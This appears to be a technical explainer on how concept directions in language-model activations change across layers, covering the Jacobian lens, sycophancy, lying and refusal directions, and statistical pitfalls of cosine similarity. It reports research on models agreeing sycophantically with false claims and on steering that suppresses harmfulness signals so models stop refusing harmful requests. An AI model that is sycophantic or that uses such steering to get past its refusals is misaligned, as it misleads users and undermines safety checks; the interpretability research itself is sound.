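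A vector moved to an earlier layer can still pass through its original layer, while a vector moved later misses the layers that would have processed it. This happened when Sinii and colleagues added their layer 26 vector after the final layer. The advantage of moving a vector earlier is limited, because the effect of adding a vector at a single layer can also fade in later layers, and the layer 28 result concerns one feature in one model.

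### Carrying a direction to the output

The same effect on the output can require different directions at different layers, so it helps to compare directions by their effect on the final activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this. The lens averages the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the stream at layer l over 1,000 text passages. It also averages over which token receives the push and over the tokens where the effect is measured, from that token to the end of the passage. This gives one matrix per layer, here called M(l).

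For a direction v at layer l, the product M(l)v estimates the average change that v causes in the final activation. Applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to this product gives the tokens that v tends to promote, at the current position or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case where M(l) is the identity matrix, so it assumes that directions keep the same meaning from layer l to the output.

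The matrix can also map a token's output vector back to a direction at the earlier layer. If the unembedding scores a token with the vector u, then adding v changes that score by about u·(Mv), which equals (Mᵀu)·v, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. For a v of fixed length, the score increases most when v points along Mᵀu, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes as the steepest steering direction for the token, to first order and on average over contexts.

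A two-dimensional example shows how much this can change a direction. Suppose that u = (0, 1), and that the later layers keep both numbers but also add twice the first number to the second:

M = [[1, 0], [2, 1]], so Mᵀu = (2, 1)

Adding (0, 1) at layer l raises the token's score by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along (2, 1) raises it by √5, or about 2.24. The best directions for this token at layer l and at the output have a cosine of only 0.45, and the difference is due entirely to the layers in between.

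Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's logit-lens vector with its Jacobian-lens vector at different depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit-lens vector is the same at every depth, so the comparison measures how much the Jacobian-lens vector's direction still has to change before the output. The average cosine between the two was near zero in the first third of the model, rose to about 0.7 between 38 and 58 per cent of depth, and approached 1 in the final layers. The near-zero value is hard to interpret because the Jacobian-lens vectors in those early layers lie in a small subspace and the lens output is mostly noise.

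Interventions suggest that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses. When Claude had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Swapping the Soccer and Rugby components of the activations made the model answer "Rugby". In a larger test, swapping one intermediate idea for another changed the answer more often when the swap used Jacobian-lens vectors than when it used logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors.

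Later layers also respond strongly to the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed each vector into the next layer's MLP and found that, in the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as long as it was for random directions. Some of this difference might be expected, because the lens vectors were chosen for their effect on the model's output. A long MLP output may also turn the stream towards another direction as well as amplify the original one. The paper also identifies a small group of attention heads that copy lens vectors from token to token with little change of direction. Such heads could supply some of the new information in n(l).

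Averaging hides effects that depend on context. If a vector raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero, even if every individual effect is large. Yan and colleagues show that for normally distributed activations, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear fit from the activation to the later outputs. Real activations are not normally distributed, and real layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were larger in layers further from the output.

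Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the average effect. Using only the 10 to 20 per cent of token positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the lens describes everything in terms of single tokens. A concept such as harmfulness has no single token. An experimenter can still use M(l) to map the concept's difference in means to the output, but the resulting list of words may describe the concept poorly.

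### Has the concept itself changed?

A low cosine between the directions from two layers shows that one is a poor estimate of the other, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the concept or now represents something else. In the drift example, the cosine fell to 0.52 although the original direction was still fully present. In the two-dimensional example, it was 0.45 although both vectors promoted the same word.

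Cosine similarity also weights each part of a vector by its length, regardless of how much that part affects the model. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for many concepts by recording the activation before Claude replied to a request such as "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical vector's squared length lay along a small set of lens vectors. When Claude had to think of something and name it, replacing its choice with another item along that small part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a replacement of the same size along the remainder.

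If two concept vectors shared only that small part, their cosine would be about 0.065, but they would still share most of what determines the answer. Behaviours other than naming the concept may depend on the rest of each vector.

Sometimes the direction changes because the content changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the word. Directions measured at that token in two different layers could have a low cosine similarity because they reflect different steps of the calculation.

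The cosine alone cannot distinguish these cases, but other measurements can help. If a probe from the earlier layer still separates the examples at the later one, the old direction is still present and the later layers have added to it. If the probe fails but the two directions cause similar changes in the final activation, the layers between have probably encoded much the same information in a different direction. If the probe fails and the effects on the output also differ, it is more plausible that the concept itself has changed. Even then, the later vector may have a different effect only because fewer layers remain to process it.

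## How does the alignment of two different concepts change with depth?

If the direction for one concept shifts from layer to layer, the direction for a related concept probably shifts too. The cosine profile shows whether the two become more or less alike. With a(l) and b(l) for the two directions at layer l, it is

c(l) = cos(a(l), b(l))

The alignment between two concept directions may fall, rise or stay level with depth. Each pattern suggests something about what the layers do, but also has other possible explanations.

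### What the shapes suggest

A short calculation helps here. Scale both directions to length 1, and take half their sum and half their difference:

s = (a + b)/2 and t = (a − b)/2

Then a = s + t and b = s − t. Because a and b have the same length, s and t are perpendicular, and the cosine depends only on how long they are:

c = (|s|² − |t|²) / (|s|² + |t|²)

The cosine is close to 1 when t is much shorter than s, 0 when they are equally long, and negative when t is longer. The length of t is 7 per cent of the length of s at a cosine of 0.99, and 93 per cent at a cosine of 0.07.

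A profile can therefore fall either because the layers add information that distinguishes the concepts, which lengthens t, or because they remove something the concepts have in common, which shortens s. An experimenter can't tell which happened from the cosine alone, and has to measure how the lengths of the sum and difference of the unscaled directions change.

| Shape of the profile | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
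|---|---|---|
| Diverging (high, then lower) | Later layers distinguish concepts that early layers represent alike | The early directions may reflect only wording that the two sets of examples share |
| Converging (low, then higher) | Later layers use both concepts for the same purpose | Both concepts may favour the same next token, or the same few dominant dimensions may grow in both directions |
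| Flat and high | The two concepts are one feature, or nearly so | The two directions may share a comparison group |
| Flat and near zero | The model represents the concepts separately | Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular anyway, and noisy estimates lower the cosine between related ones |

The alignment between different emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays roughly constant from the early-middle layers onwards. The best-documented example of two concepts becoming less aligned with depth comes from the work on sycophancy.

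### Sycophantic and genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in Qwen3-30B falls from about 0.99 to about 0.07 by layer 25, then recovers moderately from layer 30 onwards. They also measured a third direction, for sycophantic praise such as "You are brilliant". Its cosine with each agreement direction stays below 0.2 at every layer.

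The examples come from nine datasets. One consists of simple sums, and the other eight adapt statements from Marks and Tegmark about cities, Spanish words, the sizes of numbers and general facts. In each example, the user states a true or false belief, and the response agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. The researchers kept a question only if the model, without a suggested answer, gave the right one in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples and assigned it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer. Without this filter, agreement that came from the model's own error would have counted as sycophancy.

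For each behaviour, dataset and layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference in means at the last token of the response. They compared responses that showed the behaviour with all those that didn't, so the comparison group for sycophantic agreement included genuine agreement. They scaled the nine vectors for each behaviour to length 1 and took their first principal component, the single direction that best accounts for all nine. The published profile gives the cosines between these components.

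A principal component favours whatever the datasets have in common, but the datasets differ. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions from the sums and from the general facts had a cosine of 0.68. Two tokens before the end of the response, the cosine was −0.12 and the directions separated the examples poorly. However, the shape of the profile does not depend on using principal components. With plain differences in means within each dataset, the cosine between the two concepts also starts at about 0.99 and drops below 0.2 in the middle layers. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters show the same pattern.

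The directions' accuracy as probes changes in step with the profile. In layers 5 to 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probes recognised 99.8 per cent of disagreements but labelled 42 per cent of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51 per cent of genuine ones as sycophantic. In layers 65 to 80, they labelled more than 92 per cent of each kind correctly. In Qwen3-30B, the AUROC for each kind of agreement was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. With the Llama test's mix of examples, a probe that perfectly separated agreement from disagreement but could not distinguish the two kinds of agreement would have an AUROC of 0.83. So the early AUROC values need not reflect any ability to recognise sycophancy.

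### Steering the three behaviours separately

Two directions can be perpendicular even if the model always uses them together, so Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether each one changes only its own behaviour. They added or subtracted four times the difference in means at one layer at a time, then counted how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across all layers, in percentage points, and then the average of the largest change in another behaviour.

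| Vector | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement, added | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement, subtracted | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise, added | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

In Qwen3-30B, these effects first appear around layer 20, where the two agreement directions have already separated. The averages include the earlier layers, so the effects at the best layers are larger than the averages.

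The measured side effects are small, but the test could hardly have detected the most likely one, a general change in how readily the model agrees. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model already agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding the sycophancy vector therefore had little room to raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the genuine-agreement vector had little room to lower sycophantic agreement.

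A harder test, which uses questions based on popular misconceptions and no knowledge filter, avoids part of this problem. Unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time and with true claims 6.2 per cent of the time. Adding the sycophancy vector at layer 46 raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Subtracting it lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The steering was still selective, but it changed agreement by only a few points, even at a strength of 32, eight times that of the first test.

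For each behaviour, the researchers also took the space spanned by its vectors from the nine datasets and removed the part of every activation that lay in that space. In the later layers, removing the space for one behaviour reduced the AUROC for that behaviour to about chance but left the others detectable. In roughly the first ten layers, removing the space for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as the high cosine in those layers would suggest.

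### Does the split require a feature for sycophancy?

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations that can be steered independently. Their results support independent steering, but are weaker evidence that the model has a dedicated feature for sycophantic agreement, because a feature for agreement and a feature for truth could together produce the same results.

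This follows from how the directions are built. In the Llama test, half of the responses disagree with the user, a quarter agree genuinely, and a quarter agree sycophantically. With those proportions, the sum of the two agreement directions is exactly proportional to the difference in means between all agreeing and all disagreeing responses. The difference between the two directions is proportional to the difference in means between genuine and sycophantic agreement, that is, between agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one. So in the notation above, s is an agreement direction and t is a truth direction.

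On this reading, the activations in the early layers differ mainly by whether the response agrees with the user. By layer 25, they differ almost as much by whether the answer is true, so the cosine is near zero even though both kinds of agreement still share the agreement direction.

The same account predicts the steering results. The sycophancy vector would be roughly "agree" minus "true". When the user's claim is false, both parts push the model to repeat it. When the claim is true, the two parts push in opposite directions and roughly cancel. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector, which is "agree" plus "true", would similarly make the model reject true claims and have little effect on false ones. The deletion results also fit this account, because the two combined directions are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers.

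Either way, an experimenter can reduce sycophantic agreement without losing much genuine agreement. The two accounts lead to different predictions for other tasks. If the vector contains a general truth direction, it should also affect the model's answers when no user has expressed an opinion. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the relation between sycophancy and honesty as an open question.

The result for praise is easier to interpret. The researchers varied praise independently of agreement and truth, and the model could distinguish responses with praise from those without it by layer 8, much earlier than it could distinguish the two kinds of agreement. This is unsurprising because responses with praise contain different words, although the researchers varied the wording and included neutral remarks such as "perfectly adequate" as controls.

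### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to refuse harmful requests represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two separate features, found most clearly at different tokens. They studied the chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Chat models receive a user's instruction inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of harmful instructions with these tokens and 59 per cent without them. This suggested that refusal is determined partly at the template tokens, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

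To find out what each token represents, Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where models accept harmful instructions or refuse harmless ones. Models sometimes refuse a harmless instruction because it contains an alarming word, as in "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average these cases resembled more. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions mostly resembled the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, they resembled the accepted harmless ones instead. Activations at the template token start to depend on the model's decision in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

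The researchers then computed the difference in means between refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones at each token. They call the difference at the last instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one at the last template token the refusal direction. Harmfulness and refusal vary together in this contrast, so it cannot separate them. The two directions are computed the same way except for the token position.

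On Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine of about 0.1, which is around six times the typical value for random directions in 4096 dimensions but low for two vectors that both make a model refuse. Zhao and colleagues report only this average, not a value for each layer, so it does not show whether the directions diverge or converge with depth. The cosine is also hard to interpret because the two directions come from different token positions, and even a single concept can have different directions at different tokens, as the sycophancy vectors from two tokens earlier in the response illustrate.

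Further evidence comes from dividing the harmful instructions by type. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other types of harm. The same comparison between harmfulness directions gives 0.6. If the two tokens held the same information in different coordinates, the types of harm should be about equally similar at both.

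### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the tokens of a harmless instruction can make a model refuse it. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94 per cent of harmless instructions, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused all of them. This two-layer gap in one model is weak evidence that the model detects harm before it determines whether to refuse. The best layer for the harmfulness direction was also 9 in Llama 2 but about 13 in Qwen2. In both of those models, it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

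Because both vectors cause refusals, refusal rates alone cannot show what each one represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the user's instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the instruction harmful then has to answer with a word of acceptance instead of a refusal-like word.

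| Instruction | Usual answer | Steering with harmfulness | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Adding it changes many answers to "Certainly" | Adding it generally leaves "No"; subtracting it tends to produce "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtracting it changes answers to "No" | Subtracting it does not produce "No" |

Subtracting the harmfulness vector from a harmful instruction makes the model treat the request as harmless and answer "No", whereas after subtracting the refusal vector, the model still answers "Certainly". Results were similar on Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question.

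The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers added the two vectors at different tokens. They added the harmfulness vector only before the final question, so that it would affect the model's representation of the instruction but not of the question. The refusal vector had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the template. It may therefore tend to produce "No" because it acts directly on the answer. Another experiment removed this difference in placement by taking directions from several token positions and adding each one before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

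In this task, "No" is also a correct answer to a question, so when the refusal vector leaves the answer "No" unchanged, the model has not necessarily declined to answer. The vector may promote negative opening words more than it represents a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe it as mostly a surface-level refusal signal.

### Sycophancy and lying

Directions for two differently named concepts can also be similar. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asks whether a model that agrees with a false belief has noticed the error. Pandey compares two directions at the last token of the prompt, each computed from 200 pairs of prompts. In the prompts for the sycophancy direction, the user suggests an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", and each pair contrasts a wrong suggestion with a right one. The lying direction contrasts false statements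 with true ones, in prompts that ask whether the statement is true or false.

Pandey mainly compares individual attention heads across two tasks. For each head and task, Pandey takes the head's average contribution to the residual stream on false items and subtracts its average contribution on true items. Among the 20 most important heads in each of six models, the average cosine between the two resulting differences ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma 2 2B. In five of the six models, at least one of these heads had a negative cosine despite the positive average.

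In the whole residual stream, the two directions had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 at late layers of the same models. Pandey repeated the procedure with randomly shuffled labels. The 95th percentile of the resulting cosines was 0.30 to 0.50, far above the typical cosine for random vectors. The real cosines exceeded that percentile in every model, but only by 0.06 in Llama 3.1 8B and by at most 0.24.

A third direction contrasts agreeing and disagreeing on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads are important for it, but its cosine similarity with the sycophancy direction has an absolute value below 0.14 in all the models tested. The same heads can therefore write different directions for different tasks.

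The first two directions may represent a single concept, because both contrast something false with something true and differ only in format. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* and conclude that Pandey's shared heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The low cosine for matters of opinion fits their argument, because that contrast is about agreement and has no right answer. If they are right, Pandey's sycophancy direction resembles t in Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, and the opinion direction resembles s.

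The role of the shared heads is unclear, because deleting their output had opposite effects in two models. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70 per cent. This would be expected if the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong. In Qwen3-8B, however, the same kind of deletion lowered sycophantic agreement by 61 percentage points.

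The measured alignment also depends on how the directions are estimated. Pandey reports that the weight vectors of probes trained on the two tasks have a cosine of only about 0.1, although the differences in means are fairly well aligned. The suggested reason is that a trained probe also fits variation specific to its own task. The alignment of the same two concepts across layers could therefore look quite different when measured with probes than with differences in means.

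### Which information arrives first?

To separate the user's opinion from truthfulness, Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the opinion. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the last token's activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model moved back toward its original answer.

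In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, replacing the activation began to restore the right answer around layer 12, but the logit lens showed no preference for any answer until layer 17. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options instead of stating an opinion, which changed the right answer from D to B, for example. In the control, replacing the activation had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

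A few attention heads in the earlier layers carry most of the user's opinion in this model. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four were the same. So even within sycophantic agreement, the choice of prompts affects which parts of the model an experiment identifies.

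These results make a cosine profile at the last token before the answer harder to interpret. A direction from layer 14 may mostly reflect the user's suggestion, while one from layer 20 may reflect the model's upcoming answer. The cosine with another concept could therefore change between those layers even if the directions for the suggestion and the answer each stayed the same.

### Is there a documented case of convergence?

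None of these studies reports two directions that start out nearly perpendicular and end up nearly parallel. The closest case is sycophancy and lying, which Pandey measured in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine between the two directions rises to a peak between 50 and 80 per cent of depth, then falls. It exceeds the shuffled baseline through the middle and late layers, but even the late-layer values are well below 1. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' profile, the directions first separate, then only partly realign after layer 30.

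A stronger truth signal in the middle layers could explain both the rise in Pandey's profile and the fall in Vennemeyer and colleagues'. Pandey's two directions both contrast false with true, so they align better when the activations differ more by truth. The two kinds of agreement differ in truth, so the same change makes their directions less aligned. If the truth signal then weakened relative to other signals, Pandey's cosine would fall and the agreement directions would realign.

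This explanation is untested, and the published profiles come mostly from different models and token positions. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, so one could test the explanation by running both sets of prompts through that model and plotting the unscaled length of the true–false difference at each layer. If the explanation is right, that length should grow, relative to the other differences between the prompts, at the depths where one profile rises and the other falls.

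## When does a cosine between two directions mislead?

A cosine profile compares two estimated vectors, which depend on the model and on the choice of examples, comparison group and token position. Any of these choices can make the profile rise or fall even if the relation between the two concepts stays the same, or stay flat even if it changes.

### A shared comparison group

Suppose a researcher computes directions for anger and happiness by subtracting the same average, from neutral text, from the average for each emotion. With μ₁ for anger, μ₂ for happiness and μ₀ for the neutral text, the directions are

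a = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = μ₂ − μ₀

and their dot product is

a·b = μ₁·μ₂ − μ₁·μ₀ − μ₂·μ₀ + |μ₀|²

Independent vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the three means are independent, the first three terms are close to zero. If the means also have the same length L, then a·b = L², while |a|² and |b|² are both 2L². The cosine is therefore

cos(a, b) = L² / 2L² = 0.5

The same answer also follows from geometry, because if the means for anger, happiness and neutral are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from neutral to anger and from neutral to happiness are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. In 4096 dimensions this is 32 times the typical cosine between random vectors, but here it isn't evidence that anger and happiness share anything beyond not being neutral.

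The cosine also depends on the length of μ₀, the mean of the neutral examples, relative to the other two means. If μ₀ is twice as long as each of them, the cosine is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and if it is half as long, the cosine is 0.2. The cosine can therefore rise with depth just because μ₀ grows relative to the other means.

Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derive the matching formula for correlations and test it on gene-expression data. Subtracting one randomly chosen gene from all the others raised the average correlation between random pairs of genes from 0.01–0.20 to 0.58–0.72, depending on how they processed the data. In their simulations, larger samples made estimates of the false correlation more precise but did not reduce it.

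The closest example in language models is from *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026). Kuli built directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model, and subtracted the average over neutral recordings from each. At layer 24, the directions for anger and happiness had a cosine of 0.69. When Kuli steered with anger, an emotion classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry. Kuli attributes this to a component that anger, happiness and surprise share. Part of this component could come from the contrast with neutral speech, which the experiment did not test separately. It would still affect steering, because adding the anger vector also adds the shared component.

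Kuli then removed the leading shared component from all the directions, and the cosine between anger and happiness fell from 0.69 to −0.56. If three vectors are about equally similar, removing what they share leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero have pairwise cosines of −0.5. The negative cosine therefore doesn't mean that the two emotions are opposites.

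A simple check is to recompute the cosine with a different comparison group. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes contrasting a concept with its opposite from contrasting it with its absence, and only the second uses a neutral group. The average over all the concepts can also be subtracted, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with 171 emotions. For k independent means of equal length, this gives an expected cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.006 for 171 concepts but −0.33 for four. Comparing each of four equal groups with the other three, much as in the sycophancy profile, also gives −0.33, so the expected cosine for unrelated concepts is not always zero. Splitting the neutral examples between the two directions does not solve the problem, because both halves estimate the same mean.

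### Estimation noise

A direction estimated from a finite sample is the true direction plus noise. In a high-dimensional space, the noise is nearly perpendicular to both the true direction and the noise in another estimate. The noise makes the estimated vectors longer but adds little to their dot product, so their cosine shrinks toward zero.

The usual way to measure this noise is to divide the examples into two halves, estimate the direction from each, and take the cosine of the two estimates. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) gives an approximate formula for this split-half cosine:

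E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate within a class. Varshney compared harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with n = 256 and d = 1536. The measured split-half cosine was 0.979 at layer 12, where ρ was about 33, and 0.994 at layer 16, where ρ was about 61.

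Noise hardly matters for classes that differ this much, but can matter a lot for subtler contrasts. With the same n and d, the formula gives a split-half cosine of 0.60 for ρ = 6 and 0.86 for ρ = 12. If ρ doubled between two layers, the measured cosine with another concept's direction would rise even if the angle between the true directions stayed the same.

To correct for this, divide the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two split-half cosines:

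corrected cosine = c(a, b) / √(r(a) · r(b))

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the same correction for correlations. In this invented example, the observed cosine almost doubles with depth, but the corrected one is flat:

| Layer | Observed cosine | Split-half cosine of a | Split-half cosine of b | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
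| 10 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50 |

All the estimates in the formula must use the same number of examples. If the observed cosine comes from the full sample, each split-half cosine r must first be replaced by 2r/(1 + r). This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations. At layer 10, it raises 0.36 and 0.64 to 0.53 and 0.78. Without this step, the observed cosine would be overcorrected.

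The noise in the two directions must also be independent. If both use the same neutral examples, each direction should come from a different half of the data. When a split-half cosine is close to zero, the corrected value is unstable and can exceed 1, so that layer is better left out of the profile.

The halves also must not share anything irrelevant to the concept. Kuli put five of the ten speakers in each half. The anger directions from the two halves then had a cosine of 0.65, and anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, which would be a little over 0.9 after correction. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions in directions built from all ten speakers had come from shared voices. For the same reason, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) keeps all the messages about one topic in the same half.

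More data can make this problem worse. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) describes genetic changes that had no real effect, where both random halves of the cells included cells from the same clones. As the number of cells grew, the correlation between the halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24, because the noise shrank but the effect of the shared clones did not.

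A split-half cosine can also reveal a small but real change when the cosine between two directions is close to 1. Varshney compared the refusal direction in a model with the one in a copy with 4-bit weights. Their cosine was 0.965, but split-half estimates within the 4-bit copy agreed at 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so Varshney concludes that the direction had rotated.

### A few dominant dimensions

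A raw cosine gives most weight to the largest coordinates, and residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts in a base model with the corresponding direction in models trained from it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across eight overlapping sets of prompts. Tsatsos therefore disregarded the raw values and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the cosine. Using each model's own standard deviations instead of the base model's changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers.

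Centring, which subtracts the average activation, solves a different problem. Activations often lie far from the origin in a common direction, so their cosines with each other are high. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.997 between random pairs of vectors from GPT-2. Centring doesn't change a difference in means, because the subtracted average cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. Centring matters when comparing class averages without subtracting a comparison group.

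Centring can also improve an overall result while making the relevant comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. At layer 17, centring raised the correlation over all pairs of groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08 within each of the three types of group tested.

Whitening rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine is

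cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

Suppose a = (10, 1, 0) and b = (10, 0, 1), and the three coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 50, 1 and 1. The raw cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.04. The vectors share a first coordinate of 10, which is large compared with their other coordinates but small compared with its standard deviation of 50.

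These measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Raw cosine | The directions of the two vectors as an experimenter would add them to the stream |
| Centred cosine | Two class averages relative to the average activation; for differences in means, the same as the raw cosine |
| Whitened cosine | The two directions in units of normal variation; equal to the correlation between the scores of two probes that correct for covariance |
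| Score correlation | How similarly the two uncorrected directions score the same examples |

The last measure can differ sharply from the raw cosine. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) learned one direction for human preferences from each of two datasets. The directions had a cosine of 0.033, but their scores had a correlation of 0.610. Small components along a high-variance dimension are enough to cause this difference.

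Whitened cosines can mislead too. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, Σ has more than six million distinct entries. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ can't be inverted unless something is added to its diagonal, and the cosine then depends on how much is added. Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations barely vary, whether or not the model uses them. The causal inner product is a related measure that takes its covariance from the unembedding instead of the activations.

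Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, plotted the whitened cosine between two directions across the layers of two Qwen2.5 models. One direction separates correct from incorrect reasoning, and the other separates refusing harmful requests from complying with them. The cosine is negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3-billion-parameter model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7-billion-parameter model, with an average size of about 0.13. The researchers infer that improving reasoning slightly but systematically reduces safety.

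Removing the dominant principal components is an alternative to whitening. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) follows Sofroniew and colleagues in removing, separately at each layer, enough components to account for half the variance on neutral text. The number of components needed can differ between layers, so removing them could itself change the shape of a profile. The replication also keeps the raw vectors, so the researchers can check whether it does.

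### Token position and correlated labels

A profile at a single token can also change because information about the two concepts reaches that token at different layers, as with the user's opinion and the model's answer in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Plotting the profile at several token positions would show this. Both directions should come from the same position, unless the experiment is about the difference between positions.

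The format of the prompt also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested a published result on four models, with the text in either the system message or the user's message. Only one model scored clearly above chance when the text was in the system message, and only two others did when it was in the user's message.

Labels that occur together can make unrelated concepts look aligned. Suppose a model represents two concepts along perpendicular directions p and q of length 1. Half of the examples have each concept, but 75 per cent of the examples with the first concept also have the second, compared with 25 per cent of those without it. Each difference in means then picks up half of the other concept:

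a = p + 0.5q and b = q + 0.5p

Their cosine is (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8. If the model represented the second concept only weakly in early layers, with q a tenth as long, the cosine there would be 0.99. The cosine would then fall from 0.99 to 0.8 across the layers, which looks like two concepts separating, although p and q were perpendicular throughout. To avoid this, an experimenter can average the activations for each of the four label combinations separately and give the four averages equal weight.

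Less obvious differences between the examples can have the same effect. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the correct solutions are reference answers, while the incorrect ones are the model's own output. Their reasoning direction may therefore partly separate the model's writing from other text, which would make its negative cosine with the safety direction harder to interpret.

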